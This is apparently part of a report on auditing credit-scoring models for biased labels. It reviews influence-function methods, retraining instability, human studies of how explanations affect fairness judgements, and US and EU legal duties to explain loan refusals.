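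One way to test the inference is to plant biased labels and see whether the search finds them. Yang and colleagues did this with their loan data by giving each person an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and relabelling 90% of the qualified people with tag X as defaulters. On average, planted labels made up 60% of the labels the algorithm selected for misclassified people with tag X, compared with 23% for tag Y. If about half of each group was qualified, planted labels made up roughly 18% of the data, so the result for tag Y is close to what random selection would give. The search clearly responded to the bias, but 40% of the labels it selected for misclassified people with tag X were not planted.

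In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) had more success with images of handwritten digits. They relabelled 20% of the nines as fours and averaged each training image's influence over all the test images that the network got wrong. Applying a threshold to this average flagged almost 90% of the false labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. On chest X-rays, the false labels also tended to have higher average influence, but the evidence was weaker. The method also requires knowing which test predictions are wrong, and a lender may never learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

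Kim and colleagues did not plant biased labels in their data, so their success rates measure how often the search changes a prediction, not how often it finds a biased label. An auditor could add a control by repeating the search with labels from the other group. If changing those labels altered just as many predictions, the original result would be weak evidence of discrimination. For a single applicant, the auditor would have to check whether the decisions in the selected loan files were justified.

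### Randomness in retraining

Training software draws a network's initial weights and the order of the examples at random, so two networks trained on identical data can disagree about an applicant. Kim and colleagues fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine these draws, so that only the labels differed between the original run and the new one. With fixed seeds, the output depends on the data alone, an advantage that *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains. Fixing the seeds suits a question about one particular model, such as whether the model from the lender's actual training run would have approved the applicant if a few labels had been different.

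Fixing the seed does not, however, separate the effect of a label's meaning from the disturbance that any change to training causes. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found that changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced networks that varied about as much as networks trained with different random choices. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that tiny perturbations early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity fades quickly as training goes on. A changed label is present from the first pass through the data, so it can disturb training during this early period. It can also alter when training ends, since Kim and colleagues ended each run once its error on separate validation data stopped improving.

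Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, measured how often this matters. They compared networks in groups of 24 and counted the test cases on which at least two disagreed:

| Difference between the networks | German credit | Adult census | Taiwanese credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 57.0% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| One training example | 26.2% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

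These percentages are not directly comparable with those of Kim and colleagues, who looked for a change from one original network. But they show that small, arbitrary changes to the German data can alter many predictions, so some of the 38 German cases may result more from instability than from the label in question.

Instability can't explain all of the ranking's success, because it would help random choice just as much. With the same number of attempts, the ranking found more than twice as many German cases as random choice did, so it must be selecting labels with a larger than usual effect. But this conclusion is about the method as a whole, and doesn't tell an applicant whether the selected labels explain their own decision.

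Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose predicting how the data affect the whole distribution of outputs over repeated training runs. *f-INE* (2025) similarly replaces a single influence score with a statistical test, because common scores change when the training data are reshuffled. An auditor could apply the same idea by training networks on the original and the changed data with 20 random seeds each. Kim and colleagues report no such check, though it would take little compute, as one training run on the Adult data took them about a second. If 19 of the original networks refuse the applicant and only 2 of the new ones do, the labels matter. If the numbers are 11 and 9, the original refusal was largely due to chance in training, and the applicant could complain about that rather than about biased labels.

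## Human studies and use in lending

Loan officers and refused applicants use explanations to decide whether to trust the model, follow its recommendation or contest it. In controlled studies, explanations often change how fair people think a model is, but they rarely make people better at telling which of its predictions are wrong or unfair.

### Comparing coefficients with flips

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 online workers in the United States to rate the fairness of predictions about whether defendants would reoffend. The model was a logistic regression trained on the COMPAS data, so the same coefficients applied to everyone. Each participant saw six predictions with one of four kinds of explanation, the same kind each time. One listed the coefficients as strings of plus and minus signs. Another, like a flip test, stated which changes to a defendant's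 features, including race, would reverse the prediction. The other two described how often people in the same categories, or people with similar records, had reoffended.

Changing race reversed the prediction for only 23 defendants in the test data, all of them very close to the decision threshold. Every participant saw two such cases. Participants rated these predictions as less fair than the others, and the difference was larger with flip explanations, which stated that changing race would reverse the prediction, than with lists of coefficients. This is because every defendant had the same race coefficient, so a reader of the list would have had to add up the other features to find out who was near the threshold.

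The reaction also depended on what participants already believed. About a third thought that using race was fair or had no clear view. This group did not rate the original model as less fair than a version trained on adjusted data, although the adjustment had reduced the race coefficient from 0.177 to −0.036. The finer comparisons are uncertain because only about 20 people saw each combination of model and explanation. Some explanations told participants that a different race would have changed the prediction, so those participants' ratings measure disapproval of unfairness more than the ability to detect it.

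### Noticing bias and following it anyway

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied what people think of a model separately from how they use its advice. They had 350 participants predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with help from a deliberately biased logistic regression. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women.

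Some participants saw the applicant's gender, while others instead saw the applicant's university, which acted as a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. The explanation was a bar chart of each feature's contribution. For numerical features, the contribution was the coefficient times the value, as in gradient times input.

When gender was visible, participants with the chart were more likely to recognise that the model was unfair. But they also accepted fewer women than participants without the chart did, while the acceptance rate for men did not change significantly. With the proxy, the chart did not significantly change how fair people thought the model was, but it again lowered the acceptance rate for women. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalise a biased prediction instead of challenging it.

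The chart also raised accuracy, but this is a poor argument in its favour. Goyal and colleagues had assigned genders to real loan records so that women repaid late more often, and they took this link into account when they estimated accuracy, so following the bias tended to improve a participant's score.

Participants then learned that the model had failed a common fairness test, and some also saw which universities were associated with women. Among people who had the chart and the proxy, this information made both opinions and decisions fairer. Among people without the chart, learning about the bias and the universities changed opinions but not decisions. The most useful combination was therefore an explanation plus the facts about the proxy that it lacked. However, everyone received some disclosure before the second set of applicants, so no group continued as before, and part of the improvement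 may have come from practice or from realising that the study was about fairness.

### Overriding the model without better judgement

The features shown in an explanation can change people's decisions even when the model's recommendations stay the same. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) asked people to decide whether short biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Two models gave identical recommendations, but one relied on gendered words and the other on words about the job. Two groups of participants each saw one model's most predictive words, highlighted by LIME, and a third group saw no highlights.

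People who saw gendered words highlighted thought the model was less fair and overrode it more often, typically against the stereotype, for example by classifying more women as professors. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports a difference of 4.5 percentage points from people who saw job-related words. Participants overrode correct and incorrect recommendations alike, and no group made more accurate decisions than the others.

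The gap between men's and women's error rates still narrowed with gendered highlights, because the extra overrides happened to offset the model's stereotyped errors. It widened with job-related highlights, which made the same recommendations look reasonable. This widening should worry an auditor more than the failure to improve accuracy, because a lender could switch to a model that makes the same decisions using reasonable-looking proxies and expect its loan officers to override fewer of them.

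Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 48 people make parole decisions without help, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. The absolute differences in each person's accuracy between Black and White candidates, and between men and women, were smallest with the chart.

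But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and a gap measured this way shrinks as the number of decisions grows. The last column of the table gives the average gap for an unbiased person who has a 60% chance of being right in every case, which is close to the participants' actual accuracy:

| Condition | Decisions | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap expected from chance (points) |
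|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 8 | 26.6 | 24.5 | 27 |
| AI recommendation | 16 | 16.7 | 17.2 | 19 |
| Recommendation and bias chart | 32 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 14 |

Chance alone would produce gaps at least as large as those observed. Daish and colleagues say a simulation before the study found no significant effect from the unequal numbers, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The charts also came from a random number generator and did not describe a real model. The accuracy gaps are therefore no evidence that showing people a model's bias makes their decisions fairer.

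### Accurate details that hide discrimination

An explanation can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that every Black man will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. Most candidates in the data passed, so the model was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 94.8% for predicting that everyone would pass.

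In one study, 83 people each saw eight candidates and had to predict their results. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and the actual results of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it revealed how the model made its predictions.

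The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. It also trusted the model more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people reported problems with race or gender. People who saw more information reported such problems less often. Only three participants partly identified what drove the predictions, and none did so fully.

Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model's use of race and gender. The study shows that people rarely notice when the crucial attribution is missing, not that attributions mislead them. This matters because lenders decide what to include in the explanations they give.

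### Testing explanation tools on credit models

The participants in these studies were mostly online workers with no experience of the task. A lender's analysts have more time and training, and they often need to know only which features led the model to refuse a particular applicant.

Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, examined how well commercial tools answer such questions. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation, ran the evaluation with researchers at Stanford. Seven companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, applied their tools to the same credit models, and the researchers added several open-source tools. The models ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features, and were based on credit bureau records of a representative sample of American consumers from 2009 to 2017.

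The evaluation tested the tools on three tasks: finding the reasons for a refusal, tracing the sources of disparities between groups, and checking how a model behaves when economic conditions change. It assessed whether each tool reliably identified features related to the model's predictions, whether different tools identified the same features, and whether the results helped a lender act, for example by telling applicants how to improve their chances of approval.

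Some tools provided relevant information for each task, but no tool or approach was best at all of them. Blattner and colleagues conclude that much depends on how a lender chooses, sets up and monitors a tool. They did not set out to rank the products, so a lender can't use the study to choose between them. The study is still the best evidence here that explanation tools can work on realistic credit models, because it used real credit records and tools already on the market.

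A shorter paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, reports that automated tools improved fairness metrics by comparing many alternative models to find ones that discriminate less. Attributions describe a single model, and identifying the features behind a disparity does not remove the disparity.

Averaging attributions over all applicants can also hide a problem that affects only some loans. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes two studies that used Shapley values to check models of American mortgage decisions for reliance on race. In the first, Agarwal and colleagues found a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) fairer than logistic regression. In the second, Babaei and colleagues found both unfair for large loans, even though race seemed to have little influence in the full sample. An auditor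 should therefore examine local explanations separately for different kinds of loan before averaging them.

Evidence about what banks do is largely second-hand. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) cites research by Kuiper and colleagues on the views of banks and supervisors. That research suggests that banks tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough, and use explanations mainly to develop and improve those models and less for customers. Górski adds that this matches personal experience. If this is typical, many banks have little need for local approximations, because a simple model such as logistic regression already uses the same coefficients for everyone.

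### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Blattner and colleagues explain that American lenders must tell applicants the principal reasons when they refuse credit or charge a higher price. The duty to give reasons for a refusal is set by statute, in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so the 2026 rule on unequal outcomes cannot abolish it.

Coefficients alone do not identify the principal reason for refusing a loan. Suppose a lender uses the formula "score = 0.8 × income − 0.3 × debt + 0.1" and approves scores above 0.5. An applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 3 scores 0 and is refused. Compared with a typical approved applicant who has an income of 1.1 and a debt of 1, this applicant loses 0.08 points because of income and 0.6 because of debt. Debt is therefore the principal reason for the refusal, even though income has the larger coefficient.

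If the lender instead compares the applicant with someone whose income and debt are both 2.5, income accounts for 1.2 points and debt for only 0.15. A local linear model can therefore supply the reasons only after the lender has chosen a reference input and can defend that choice. In a neural network, the same formula must also hold for both people, or the differences will not add up to the gap between their scores.

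The law on unequal outcomes is less settled. When Blattner and colleagues wrote in 2023, lenders had to investigate whether their models had disproportionate effects on protected groups and, if so, look for alternatives. The 2026 rule removed the effects test for credit in general, but the rule is being challenged in court. Lenders that must check for disproportionate effects can't do so with local coefficients, because these don't include approval rates. The coefficients can at most suggest which features to investigate.

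### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that scholars argued for six years about whether this was a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice addressed the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

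The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the Court requires the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" clearly enough to show people what role their data played. Disclosing the algorithm or every step of the calculation is not enough. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

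A list of coefficients alone would probably fail this standard, because it resembles the technical disclosure that the Court considered insufficient. But the Court also suggested that a company could explain how much the result would have changed with different personal data, and a local linear model can help provide that explanation. In the credit network, applicant B has an income of 1 and belongs to the group with a = 1. B's formula correctly implies that an income above 1.5 would have led to approval.

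The same approach misleads an applicant from that group with an income of −0.5. The first hidden unit is off, so the local coefficient on income is 0, and a lender relying on it would tell the applicant that income made no difference. But this applicant would also get the loan with an income above 1.5. A lender that wants to describe how different data would affect the decision should therefore run the model on those data instead of extending the local formula beyond its linear region.

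The revised Consumer Credit Directive has a more specific rule. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request a clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involves automated processing. The explanation must cover the logic, risks and significance of the processing, and its effects on the decision. The consumer can also ask for human intervention and a review. These provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles. Górski points out that the Directive is easier to invoke than the GDPR's rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing, because the assessment only has to involve such processing.

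The Directive does not define "logic" precisely. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court, applying similar wording in the GDPR, required companies to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, and that an Austrian court took a similar view. In an earlier credit-scoring case, a legal adviser to the Court of Justice recommended disclosing both the overall weights and the reasons for the individual result. A refused applicant would learn very little from overall weights if the model treats people in different linear regions differently. The Amsterdam ruling dates from 2023, before the Court of Justice explained what a company must tell the person affected.

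Górski argues that technical explanations can become a "regulatory fiction" that formally satisfies the law but gives the consumer nothing to act on. A judge explains a ruling with facts, legal rules and an argument that connects them, and nobody expects a description of the judge's brain activity. On this view, a lender should likewise explain why the facts justify a refusal. Local coefficients could support such a justification by identifying the facts that mattered, but they cannot show that relying on them was reasonable.

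This is a sensible reading of what an applicant needs, but a lender can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how the model reached its decision. The justification should therefore match the model's behaviour, and checking that requires the technical evidence that Górski considers insufficient.

### Article 86 and testing for bias

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems adversely affect them. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Coefficients might help explain the main elements, but they do not show whether a loan officer reviewed the score or could overrule it.

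Article 86 may have little effect on consumer lending. Under its third paragraph, the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead in credit scoring. The Directive does not cover mortgages, so Article 86 could still matter there.

IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is among the remedies in a different chapter, so it may not take effect on the same date.

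Another recent change, an EU regulation, may help fairness audits more than any of these rights. According to IT Finanzmagazin, since July 2026 it has allowed developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must pseudonymise the data, restrict access to it, delete it after the test and document their reasons for using it. An auditor with this data can compare outcomes between groups and look for proxies for group membership.

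### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Legal duties to explain rest on the assumption that an explanation will help the person who receives it. Bordt and colleagues argue that whether it does depends on whose interests the explanation serves. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination wants evidence of it, while the lender wants an explanation that nobody can contest.

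A lender can get an explanation that suits it without lying. Bordt and colleagues describe several choices that affect an explanation, each of which a lender could defend as reasonable: the explanation method and its settings, the model, and the reference data. On a set of medical records, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction for the same person differently depending on the model. For each applicant in the German credit data, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactual explanations, each describing a change that would reverse the decision. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for another.

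In another test, researchers trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained it again on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two versions were hard to tell apart, so an explanation can look normal even when the model has learned nothing useful.

Bordt and colleagues then consider whether an independent examiner could ensure that the lender's explanations are honest. To check that an explanation matches the model, the examiner must be able to query the model. But an examiner with that access can test for discrimination directly, so the explanation becomes unnecessary. The theorems on outside audits support this conclusion by showing how hard it can be to verify explanations without such access.

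This is a strong argument against letting a regulator rely on a lender's own explanations. It is a weaker argument against applicants relying on them, since applicants usually can't query the model at all. An explanation can help an applicant by naming a fact they can check, whether or not it describes the whole model. If a lender names debt as the main reason for a refusal, an applicant whose recorded debt is wrong can ask for a correction, even if the lender chose that reason because it sounded respectable.

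Explanations are also more useful inside a lender that wants to find its own mistakes. Bordt and colleagues accept that explanations can identify some of the factors behind a decision and help with debugging, and the evaluation by Blattner and colleagues supports this. But teams within a company can also have different interests. A compliance team searching for discrimination may want different explanations from a sales team that wants to keep using the model.

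An exact formula derived from the activation pattern would leave the lender fewer choices, because it has no sampling method or neighbourhood width to adjust. Anyone with the weights can reproduce it. The lender would still choose which model to train and which reference to use when turning coefficients into reasons. A regulator could prescribe the same reference for every lender, such as the average applicant just above the approval threshold.
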